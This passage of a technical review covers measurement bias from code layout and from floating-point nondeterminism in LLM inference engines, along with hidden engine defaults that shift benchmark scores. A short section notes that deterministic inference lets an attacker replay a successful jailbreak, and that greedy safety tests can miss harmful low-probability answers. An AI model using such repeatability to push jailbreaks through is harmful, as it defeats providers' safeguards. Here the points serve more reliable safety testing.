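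Ubuntu's developers have since tested -O3 on far more software. *Benchmarking a distribution (and some -O3 results)* describes how they rebuilt a whole Ubuntu release with -O3 and compared it with the published version, which used -O2 by default. The -O3 build performed slightly worse and its packages were slightly bigger, so they went back to -O2.

### The average layout and the shipped layout

Ubuntu's developers compared finished packages, each with the layout its users would get, whereas Stabilizer estimates average performance over random layouts that users don't run. If version B is 2% slower than version A only because of an unlucky layout, B's users still wait 2% longer.

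The average over random layouts suits a compiler developer, who wants to know whether an optimisation will help programs that nobody has written yet. It also suits a team that changes its program every week, because the next edit will probably alter the layout again. A manufacturer about to install one final binary on a million devices should time that binary instead.

The average also depends on which layouts go into it. Stabilizer scatters functions that a linker would normally place together, so its average may differ from the average over layouts that occur in practice. Randomising the layout can also hide the benefit of an optimisation that works by improving it. Curtsinger and Berger therefore let users turn off each kind of randomisation separately. A developer testing an optimisation of the stack layout would randomise only the code and the heap.

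Some tools choose a good layout deliberately. *BOLT* (Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, 2018) describes a post-link optimiser, a program that rearranges a finished binary. BOLT uses a profile, a record of which parts of the code run most often during normal use, to decide on the new layout. It places code that runs in sequence side by side, moves rarely used code away from frequently used code, and reorders the functions.

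BOLT sped up five programs from Facebook's data centres by an average of 5.4%, although the developers had already used a profile to order the functions. The largest gain was 8.0%, for the virtual machine that runs Facebook's PHP code. BOLT packed most of that program's frequently used code, previously spread over 148 MB, into about 4 MB, and instruction-cache misses fell by 18%. With BOLT, the Clang compiler completed a large build 15% faster than with other profile-based optimisations alone. BOLT also makes some changes unrelated to layout, but Panchenko and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to layout.

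Randomizing the order of functions would undo the work of a tool that optimizes that order. Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-PROPELLER*, therefore kept conditions as constant as possible. They used AlphaEvolve to improve the layout rules of Propeller, Google's counterpart to BOLT. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and measured results guide the search. They switched off address randomization, fixed the processor's clock speed and ran each candidate ten times. Results varied by 0.02% to 0.04% between runs. Clang ran 1.6% faster with the new rules than with the best existing method for arranging code within functions, and a separately tuned version improved the performance of Google's search software by 0.23%.

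Such small variation between runs does not rule out a lucky layout. Picking the best of the search's 1,200 trials favours layouts that happen to suit the processor as well as those that follow a better rule. The settings found on Clang also helped the programs LevelDB and Redis, which is some evidence for a better rule, but they brought no gain on the search software until the team retuned them.

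Collingbourne's linker option inserts small random gaps between pieces of code. If the gain persists in several copies of the program with different gaps, it comes from the order of the code and not from one lucky set of addresses. Beyls (2016), in slides on measurement bias in LLVM, had already raised the idea of randomisation that leaves layout optimisations intact. The *RFC* proposal gives this as a further reason to prefer gaps to shuffling.

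In the discussion of *RFC*, one developer suggests applying BOLT to both versions of a program instead of randomising their layouts, but offers no data. Another replies that slightly shifting even a BOLT-optimised layout may speed up or slow down the program, because BOLT does not account for every feature of the processor.

### What benchmarkers use now

Few people can run Stabilizer today. Curtsinger and Berger's original code requires LLVM 3.1, a version from 2012, and nobody actively maintains it, according to its README. Hans Kristian Rosbach maintains a later version that partly supports LLVM 12. In that version, moving functions or the stack can still crash programs, but heap and link-order randomization seem to work. Rosbach suspects that the tool attracted few users because it required extensive changes to most projects' build processes.

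Stabilizer's successors are simpler because they create several binaries with different layouts and don't change a binary's layout while it runs. Go's benchmark runner does this by shuffling functions, and its configuration file cites the Stabilizer paper. LLVM's *run benchmark* script, which developers use to measure changes to the linker, builds several copies of each version with random gaps. It also varies the environment size and alternates between the old and new versions, so that gradual changes in the machine affect both.

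The script's example uses 16 copies and 512 runs of each version, then compares all the old times with all the new ones. That can overstate the precision, because 512 runs of 16 binaries sample only 16 code layouts. Suppose the standard deviation is 1% from layout and 0.5% from other noise. Treating all runs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.05% for each version's average, but the correct figure is about 0.25%. Averaging each copy's 32 runs first, then comparing the two sets of 16 averages, avoids this mistake.

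Other developers try to keep the layout constant. Poirier and colleagues did so for their JavaScript optimisation and ran each measurement 50 times. Keeping the layout constant removes the difference in layout but gives a result for only one layout. The developer iluuu1994, who opened *Issue 148042*, asked for a tool that would line up the functions of two binaries by filling the gaps with instructions that do nothing.

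This effort is more worthwhile when the effect being measured is small. In *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a discussion of LLVM's results on a newer SPEC suite, one participant points out that many of the differences are below 0.5%, small enough for layout to explain. Scherer lists Stabilizer among useful resources but finds that running benchmarks the way people normally run programs usually works well enough. Scherer reserves elaborate precautions for work where very small differences matter.

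## How the inference stack changes what a model writes

A change of inference stack can alter a model's output, whereas a change of memory layout affects only a program's speed. Computers round after almost every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms, and different stacks add in different orders.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16. It stores a sign, a power of two and seven binary digits after the point, so it has only 128 values from 1 up to 2, spaced 0.0078125 apart. The spacing doubles at each power of two and reaches 0.125 for numbers between 16 and 32. A number between two of these values is rounded to the nearer one.

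Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. The nearest available values are 1 and 1.0078125, with a midpoint of about 1.0039, so the sum rounds up to 1.0078125. In the second order, adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. The second result is lower because rounding removes each small number before the two can be combined.

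Floating-point addition isn't associative, which means that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). In ordinary arithmetic the two are always equal. The 32-bit format FP32, which keeps 23 binary digits, gives the same result in either order for some sums but not all. For example, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order.

Kernels commonly keep running totals in 32 bits and round to 16 only when they store a result, so adding the same numbers in a different order usually gives the same stored value. But if the two totals fall on either side of the midpoint between two neighboring 16-bit values, they round to different ones. A model such as Llama 3.1 8B computes more than a million such sums for each token, so some stored values will differ, and those differences affect the calculations in later layers.

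### Why the batch size changes the order

A GPU kernel runs fastest when all of the GPU's cores are busy. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses H100 cards, which have 114 cores each. When a batch contains many requests, each core can add up whole rows of numbers from start to end. That would leave some cores idle in a small batch, so the kernel splits each row among several cores and then adds their partial sums. Engineers call this a split reduction.

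Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, use two cores and a row of four numbers to show how batch size can change a result. If the row is alone in the batch, the cores compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other rows join it, one core handles the whole row and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The same row may therefore have a sum that differs in the last digit.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He goes through the affected operations. The simplest is normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers by their overall size. Finding that size means adding up their squares, and this sum behaves just like the row of four numbers.

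In matrix multiplication, each output number is a sum of products, often thousands of them. The kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each tile to one core. A 1,024 by 1,024 output split into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, which would leave 50 of an H100's 114 cores idle. To use the idle cores, the kernel may also split the sums. For very small batches, it may switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add the products in a different order.

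Attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, is the hardest case. Each new token requires a sum over all the stored ones. A kernel that splits 1,000 stored tokens across four cores gives each core 250, but under a different load it would split them differently. The order of addition can also depend on how much of the prompt the engine has already stored. If a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored and new tokens separately, a prompt of 128 new tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already stored, the same prompt takes three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the 48 new ones. This probably explains why prefix caching changed some of the answers in Verma's GSM8K runs.

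Besides splitting sums differently, an engine may switch to another kernel when the number of tokens in the batch changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the source code does not show which kernels agree. Two versions of an attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 output probabilities, while 18 settings of a different kernel agreed to the last bit.

### Server load or thread timing

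A common explanation for varying outputs at temperature 0 is the timing of the GPU's cores. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first, which can change from run to run. Yuan and colleagues describe the cause roughly this way, and He quotes their passage as an example of the usual view.

He objects that language models hardly ever add numbers this way. Kernels for generating text normally combine partial sums in a set order, even when the cores finish in a different order. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests should therefore return the same answers.

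Outputs vary because the set of requests processed together varies. When He multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, the results differed by up to 1,669. The example is extreme because it adds products as large as a million that mostly cancel. Repeating either calculation gives the same result. On a public server, the number of other users changes from moment to moment, which changes the batch size and with it the order of addition. Each batch size gives a repeatable result, as each of Mytkowicz's link orders does, but the user can't see or control the batch size. The argument isn't specific to GPUs, and He expects the same effect on other processors.

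Later evidence supports this as the main cause but not the only one. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly on an H100 with nothing else in the batch. Under greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B still produced two different texts in four runs. The variation stopped when they switched off their software's default attention kernel, which comes from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, but they did not establish what inside the kernel varied. A tester who sends requests one at a time therefore removes the effect of load but may still have to check the kernels.

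### From a rounding error to a different answer

Suppose token A has the highest logit on one stack and token B the second highest, with a gap of

g = z_A − z_B

A second stack changes the two logits by d_A and d_B. Greedy decoding picks B instead of A if

d_B − d_A > g

The chosen token changes when the gap between the top two logits is smaller than the change in that gap. If the gap and the change are equal, the logits tie and the engine applies its tie-breaking rule. SGLang, for instance, picks the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

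Yuan and colleagues report the token probabilities at a point where two runs of one model diverged. In the first run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Lowering only the logit of "know" by 0.125 turns the first set of probabilities almost exactly into the second. For a logit between 16 and 32, 0.125 is the smallest change BF16 can represent. Qi and colleagues traced a similar case in their cuDNN runs. At step 280, one logit moved by the same amount, from 24.625 to 24.5, and the ranking of two tokens reversed.

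Once one token differs, the texts separate quickly. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again under a live load. The two outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that difference, most of the texts they plotted had almost no further run of matching tokens, because the model was continuing a different sentence.

A model's wording can change without changing its answer. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server running Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text of its solutions changed on 790 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, and the final answer changed on 33. A change in output has more direct consequences when the output is a command to another program. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests for such commands, and two produced a different command when the make-up of the batch changed.

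Near ties are uncommon. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying companions and recorded the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01 points, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5. The logits wobbled by similar amounts everywhere, but the softmax formula passes the wobble on unevenly. If one logit changes by a small amount d, the probability p of its token changes by about

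p × (1 − p) × d

With d = 0.125, a token at 50% moves by about 3 points and a token at 99% by about 0.1.

The numerical noise was about the same size for all the models tested and on four kinds of chip, including Huawei's. If that holds generally, some models' answers change more often than others' because they have more near ties or write longer answers, not because their arithmetic is noisier. The effect of batch size is less settled. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues, who also varied the hardware, found more with smaller ones.

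### Long answers and sampling

If each token has a chance q of changing, the chance of at least one change in an answer of n tokens is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is one in 10,000, an answer of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of diverging, and one of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Reasoning models commonly produce thousands of tokens because they write out long working before they answer. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely next tokens in such working are often very close in probability. They ran DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on 500 mathematics problems in 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The texts diverged on over 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. This suggests that, in safety tests, rounding has many more chances to change the decision of a model that deliberates at length than that of a model that refuses in its first few words.

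Sampling changes the effect but doesn't remove it. In the "know" and "have" example, greedy decoding always picks different words in the two runs. A sampler with a fixed seed would use the same random number in both runs and pick different words for fewer than 4% of random numbers. But with sampling, the effect can change any uncertain token, not only near ties, so individual texts still diverge.

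A tiny change in a logit can reverse a greedy answer, as in the earlier example of "Sorry" and "Sure". But if the change acts on a single early word, it moves the average over many samples by a few points at most. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several times and reporting the mean with error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. Taking more samples does not remove setup bias, however.

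### Batch-invariant kernels

Horace He tested how much a server's answers vary by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text states Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct.

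He then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of how many other requests share the batch. All 1,000 texts came out identical. The test used one prompt on one model, but only the kernels changed, so the result is strong evidence for He's account of the cause.

The simplest remedy for normalisation is to keep each row on one core, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small. For matrix multiplication, He compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention has to be split to run fast enough, so He fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. A sequence of 1,000 stored tokens is split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever the load.

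On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after Horace He improved its attention kernel.

### Deterministic modes and their cost

SGLang and vLLM soon offered deterministic modes built on the same idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 50 trials in which SGLang's normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while its deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode is off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes vLLM's version as a beta feature.

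Batch invariance slows every request on the server, including those that don't need it. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang producing 931 tokens a second with eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven required a deterministic answer, the rate for the whole batch fell to 415.

Their own method, LLM-42, generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks it. After a few dozen tokens, it runs them through the model again in a group of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next one from the check and generates the rest again. It also replaces the stored attention data with the checked version, so no rounding difference carries over. Only requests marked as deterministic go through the check. In the same test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second.

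Other methods keep the fast kernels and control their inputs. For a given batch size, most kernels treat every position in the batch alike, so a request's result stays the same as long as the batch size does not change. CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to a constant size with dummy entries during generation. BlockLock fixes the batch dimensions in a similar way but lets prompts share a batch. Detent fixes the few values the engine uses to choose a kernel, so that the choice no longer depends on load.

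| Measured by | Method | Cost compared with the normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | First batch-invariant version of vLLM, improved | 1.6 times the total time |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.34 times the total time on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.6–6.3 times the time per token |
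| Xin and colleagues | vLLM's deterministic mode | 2.8–10.3 times the time per token |
| Zhao and colleagues | CoRun | 1.7 times the time for one generation step |
| Gond and colleagues | LLM-42, with 2% of requests deterministic | 1.03 times the median response time |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the time per token |

The figures come from different models, GPUs and loads, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some of the largest come from overloaded servers, where requests arrived faster than the slow mode could answer them. The inventors of a rival method made most of the unfavourable measurements. Xin and colleagues compared LLM-42 and Detent directly and found that, on live traffic with every request deterministic, LLM-42's median response time was about four to five times as long as Detent's. LLM-42 was slightly faster in bulk processing of long documents when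 no more than 20% of requests needed determinism.

Even a threefold slowdown matters little for a safety test of a few hundred prompts, and Gond and colleagues list safety audits among the tasks that need exact repetition. A provider with millions of users has more reason to leave the mode off. If the test runs with the mode on and the deployed model runs with it off, the two stacks will differ even with the same engine and hardware.

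### What a deterministic mode leaves open

In the earlier model y = μ + b + e, a deterministic mode removes the run-to-run noise e but leaves the setup bias b. He notes that another GPU or software version may return a different value, and will return it just as consistently. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude other hardware, kernel versions, number formats and GPU counts from CoRun's guarantee. Detent's outputs can change when an engineer retunes it for a different load.

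*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's output can depend on the GPU. Software libraries use different kernels on different GPUs, and the GPUs' matrix units round intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Many kernels are also tuned automatically by timing several configurations and keeping the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three types of GPU, it selected the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the selected configuration for one of the nine shapes.

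Higher precision helps because it shrinks the rounding errors until they rarely exceed the gap between two tokens' scores, but full FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of problems diverged. Cooper and colleagues tested its matrix multiplication on seven cases, and the three GPUs did not all agree exactly in any of them. Their own kernels, which fix the order of addition for each matrix shape and avoid the undocumented units, gave identical results on all three GPUs in all seven cases. These kernels cover only a model's linear layers, the large matrix multiplications by its weights, so attention could still differ between GPUs.

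The number of GPUs can also affect what a model writes. When several GPUs share a model, each computes part of a sum, so adding a GPU regroups the terms. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes kernels that always add terms in the same tree of pairs, regardless of the number of GPUs.

Exact arithmetic also can't make outputs match if the prompts differ. The default template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues noticed that when their runs extended past midnight, the same test questions reached the model as different prompts. This could raise the apparent disagreement between GPUs by as much as 37.6 percentage points in cases that would otherwise have shown none. They fixed the date for all their reported results. Like the environment variables that biased Mytkowicz's event counts, the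 date was a default that nobody had considered part of the experiment.

### The case against determinism

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against deterministic inference as a goal. They argue that a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a test that records one answer per prompt misses the others. This matters for safety because a model that refuses in its most probable answer may still comply in a less probable one. They report that deterministic runs underestimate such risks.

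The objection is valid for greedy decoding. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt in 2% of samples, greedy decoding will normally produce a refusal, however often the tester repeats it. A hundred samples have an 87% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

Deterministic inference doesn't require greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues include "no sampling" in their definition of bitwise determinism, but the modes in SGLang and vLLM accept a temperature above 0 together with a seed. A tester can draw a hundred samples with a hundred seeds, estimate the rate of harmful answers and later replay any sample exactly by reusing its seed. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 answers sampled at temperature 1 under different loads, and every bit matched. The existing modes are less reliable in mixed traffic. In the same tests, SGLang's seeded answers changed whenever another request in the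 batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule.

Rounding noise would also be a poor substitute for sampling. In the Feynman test, the two continuations must have been nearly tied for rounding to reverse them, so sampling at temperature 1 would have produced them about equally often, but the server produced one 992 times and the other 8 times. That split reflects the batch sizes that happened to occur and is almost no evidence of the model's probabilities. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish intended sampling from numerical noise, and they want variation in a test to reflect the model's own uncertainty.

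Their objection does apply to variation that comes from the stack. Users on a busy server will receive some answers that a test with one fixed order of addition never produces. To measure how often this changes a refusal, a tester has to vary the batch size, the GPU or the engine, as Mytkowicz and colleagues varied link order. Deterministic kernels make the results easier to interpret, because two runs on the same setup agree exactly and any difference must come from what the tester changed.

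Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism lets an attacker repeat a successful jailbreak reliably. This is a real drawback for a service that always decodes greedily. A provider could avoid much of this risk by drawing a new secret seed for each request and recording it. Users would still get varied answers, and an investigator could reproduce a harmful one.

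## Experiments that change only the engine, the hardware or the batch size

Switching engines usually changes several layers of the inference stack at once, so Pape and colleagues held as many other layers constant as they could. They ran five models on one H100 GPU in a 16-bit format, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. They also put each question in the model's own template before sending it to the engine, so that no engine could apply a different one. They changed only the software, comparing vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama against the transformers library as the reference.

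The benchmarks besides GSM8K were GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions with four options each), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The table shows the gap in points between the highest and lowest of the six scores.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
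| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The paper's headline figure of 16.6 points comes from one model on GSM8K. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B (DeepSeek 7B below) scored 78.47% with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama, while the three Qwen3 models varied by less than 0.4 points on the same questions. The spreads on GPQA are more even across models, but each question there is worth half a point, and Llama's scores of 22% to 26% are at about the level of chance.

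DeepSeek 7B gave different final answers under Ollama and transformers on 361 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions (27.37%). The fall in the score accounts for a net 219 of these. The other 142 were either changes between right and wrong that offset each other in the score, or changes from one wrong number to another, which churn does not count.

The five models almost always ranked in the same order, whichever engine ran them all. The one exception was on GPQA. Qwen3 4B beat DeepSeek 7B on every engine except LMDeploy, where it lost by one question. Rankings are less reliable when the models run on different engines. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B beat DeepSeek 7B with all six engines, but Llama's score with Ollama (74.30%) was lower than DeepSeek's with transformers (78.47%).

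No engine scored best on all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Transformers had the best average rank, but vLLM ranked first when either GSM8K or Qwen3 Thinking 30B was left out. A tester could therefore raise a score by trying several engines and reporting the best result, though Pape and colleagues have no evidence that anyone has done so.

### Hidden defaults

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues switched off one feature at a time on three of the models. Two default settings had the largest effects.

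One difference between the engines was an extra start token, which marks the beginning of a text. The templates for Llama and DeepSeek already include this token, but Ollama added another, even when told to pass the prompt through unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for DeepSeek 7B. The duplicate apparently disrupted the models' responses.

The other is a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. Ollama sets it to 1.1 by default, while 1.0 turns it off. Usually, the engine divides a token's logit by the penalty if the logit is positive and the token has already appeared. A logit of 22 becomes 20, which makes the token about seven times less likely relative to one that hasn't appeared. That drop of 2 is sixteen times the rounding step of 0.125 in the earlier example of "know" and "have". Such a penalty is especially unsuitable for worked mathematics, which has to repeat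 numbers from the question.

The table gives the change in score when the researchers removed each feature. For the last three rows, it gives the range across all the engines and models they tested.

| Change | Engine and model | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove extra start token | Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | +8.34 | +4.55 |
| Remove extra start token | Ollama, DeepSeek 7B | +7.35 | +2.02 |
| Remove extra start token | LMDeploy, DeepSeek 7B | +4.70 | 0.00 |
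| Turn off repetition penalty | Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | +1.67 | +2.02 |
| Turn off repetition penalty | Ollama, DeepSeek 7B | +11.67 | +1.52 |
| Turn off prefix caching | Four engines, three models | −1.06 to +0.46 | −1.01 to +3.54 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs | vLLM and SGLang, three models | 0.00 to +0.15 | −1.52 to +1.52 |
| Fix tie-breaking | LMDeploy, three models | −0.45 to +0.08 | −3.54 to 0.00 |

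Other settings can distort scores even more. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its reasoning before it answered, so the benchmark had no answer to score. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before scoring, raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% because the benchmark counted a few stray letters in the error messages as correct answers. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%.

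In a third benchmark, the paper prescribed sampling, but the released script decoded greedily. This changed one model's score by 40 points and switched 274 of the 500 questions between right and wrong. Each of these three faults affected only one of the ten models, so the other models' results did not reveal it. Berriche and colleagues changed settings rather than engines, but a new engine can introduce a different stop rule or length limit without the tester noticing.

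### What remains after correcting the settings

The other three rows of the table concern arithmetic. Prefix caching changes the order of addition. CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of GPU operations that an engine replays to save time. Tie-breaking matters when two tokens have exactly the same 16-bit logit. PyTorch, the library that transformers is built on, then picks the token that comes first in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks whichever one its parallel threads happen to select.

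None of these features consistently raised or lowered scores. Some individual answers changed even when the overall score did not. Pape and colleagues also compared the models' intermediate results layer by layer and found that small differences built up until they changed a token, with no single layer responsible.

Arithmetic appears to account for little of the 16.6 points. With Ollama left out and LMDeploy's extra start token removed, DeepSeek 7B's scores on GSM8K range from 78.24% to 78.47%, a difference of 0.23 points, or three questions out of 1,319.

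Ollama's gap is harder to divide between its two default settings, because the researchers report no run with both corrected. Ollama still trailed transformers by 4.9 points with the penalty off, and by 9.3 with the start token removed. The two gains add up to 19.0 points, more than the whole gap, so the effects must overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains add up to 10.0 points and the gap is 9.9. Settings errors probably account for nearly all of the headline spread on GSM8K.

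Arithmetic differences affect GPQA more than GSM8K. Neither default changed Qwen3 4B's overall score, so this model's score differences between engines roughly measure the effect of arithmetic alone. They were 0.4 points on GSM8K and 4.1 points, or about eight questions, on GPQA. The single ranking reversal also seems to be a chance result of arithmetic differences. When the researchers made LMDeploy break ties as PyTorch does, DeepSeek 7B lost seven questions on GPQA and fell behind Qwen3 4B again.

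A leaderboard gap of half a point on a benchmark of this size could therefore come from the engine, even when all the settings match. If the gap is ten points, the tester should check the prompt and the decoding settings first.

### Twelve seeds and three repeats

Each score is an average over twelve seeds. The standard deviation is usually zero because greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the twelve runs amount to one sample of the setup, like Curtsinger and Berger's 100 runs of one binary. vLLM was the main exception, with a standard deviation of 2.56 points for Qwen3 Thinking 30B on GPQA.

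Three smaller experiments changed the setup, each with Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek 7B on GSM8K. On an L40, a different type of GPU, the spread rose slightly, to 11.45 points for Llama and 17.21 for DeepSeek. Pape and colleagues conclude that the differences come from the software and not the chip. That holds for the large differences, since Ollama's defaults are the same on any GPU, but the small ones did not carry over. Among the four programs without an extra start token, transformers gave DeepSeek its highest score on the H100 and its lowest on the L40.

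With four requests per batch, the researchers could compare only transformers, vLLM, SGLang and LMDeploy. The spread between engines was 0.22 points for Llama and 4.55 for DeepSeek. Almost all of the DeepSeek spread came from LMDeploy, which was still adding its start token. Increasing the batch size from one request to four changed no engine's score by more than about half a point.

At temperature 0.7, Llama scored 73.3% and DeepSeek 61.7% on Ollama, almost the same as under greedy decoding. An extra token and a penalty change the models' output probabilities, so averaging over samples doesn't remove their effect.

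### Wrappers, default limits and bias benchmarks

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* reports an experiment covering every combination of three models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B), five ways of running them, six benchmarks and four sets of generation settings. Each model had to generate about 7.2 million answers, which was feasible because the models were small.

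The reference was transformers called directly. The alternatives were vLLM, Ollama and two wrappers around transformers (its own pipeline and LangChain). The settings ranged from greedy decoding with a common length limit to each program's defaults.

For each model and benchmark, the team calculated the variance of the score across the five programs, then averaged these variances. On a 0-to-1 score scale, the average variance was 0.00074 under greedy decoding and 0.00190 with each program's defaults. From the ratio of the two, the team attributes 39% of the variance to the engine and the other 61% to sampling and default settings. The two variances come from separate runs, and the team warns that the steps between them are not an exact causal breakdown.

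The 39% also includes differences that don't come from arithmetic. Under greedy decoding, LangChain moved Llama's scores by 4.9 points on average. It used the same engine and weights as the reference, so the way it handled the prompt must have caused the change. vLLM used different kernels but moved Llama's scores by only 0.1 points on average.

For Qwen, vLLM differed from the reference by 2.5 points on average. The paper attributes this to vLLM's kernels, but the repetition penalty, the same hidden default that lowered Ollama's scores in the larger study, may well explain it. According to the paper's list of default settings, Qwen's configuration sets a penalty of 1.1, which transformers applies and vLLM ignores. The paper says the greedy runs fixed the temperature, seed and length limit, but it doesn't mention a penalty. Llama and Gemma have no penalty in either program, and vLLM matched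 the reference almost exactly for both models. Ollama, which applies a penalty of 1.1 by default, was also closer to the reference for Qwen than vLLM was, despite using converted weights.

The paper is also inconsistent about precision. Its description of the setup lists FP16 weights, but its discussion of the Qwen result lists bfloat16 (BF16) for both vLLM and the reference. FP16 has three more bits of precision than BF16, so the expected size of the rounding errors depends on which format was used.

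Two of the benchmarks measure social bias, which is closer to safety testing than mathematics is. BBQ consists of questions about people from different groups. Some of the questions give too little information to answer, and the right choice is then "Unknown". StereoSet tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. The programs' results differed significantly on factual benchmarks in seven of the 12 combinations of model and settings, and on bias benchmarks in four, all four with Llama.

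This smaller effect on bias seems to depend on the default settings. With those settings, the factual scores of Gemma and Qwen changed by more than 4 points and their bias scores by about 0.4. With greedy decoding, Llama's scores changed more on the bias benchmarks (an average of 3.7 points) than on the factual ones (1.2). Gemma's bias scores also changed more than its factual scores, but both changes were much smaller than Llama's.

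The likely reason is that the engines have different default length limits. vLLM stops after 16 new tokens and transformers after 20, while Ollama has no limit. The bias benchmarks require only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, which fits within these limits, but two of the four factual benchmarks require free-text answers. When the team set the same limit of 256 tokens everywhere, the shift in factual scores fell below one point for both Gemma and Qwen. Llama's shift rose from 7.9 points to 9.5, so something else affected that model.

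Many verdicts can also flip when the overall score shifts only slightly. With Llama, some combinations of program and settings changed the verdict on up to 48% of StereoSet's items. On BBQ, 14 of Llama's 16 combinations flipped more than 5% of the verdicts, compared with four of 16 for each of the other two models. An engine that leaves one model's bias score intact may therefore change many of another model's verdicts.

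### A different attention kernel in the same engine

Verma kept the same engine, vLLM, but switched its attention kernels from the FlashAttention library to the FlashInfer library. The model, prompts and greedy decoding stayed the same. On 256 GSM8K questions with a limit of 256 tokens, the text changed in 52% of answers from Qwen3-8B, 43% from Mistral-7B and 39% from Llama 3.1 8B. With a limit of 512 tokens, the figure for Qwen was 55%. When he reran Qwen on the same kernels, fewer than 1% of the texts changed, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the difference.

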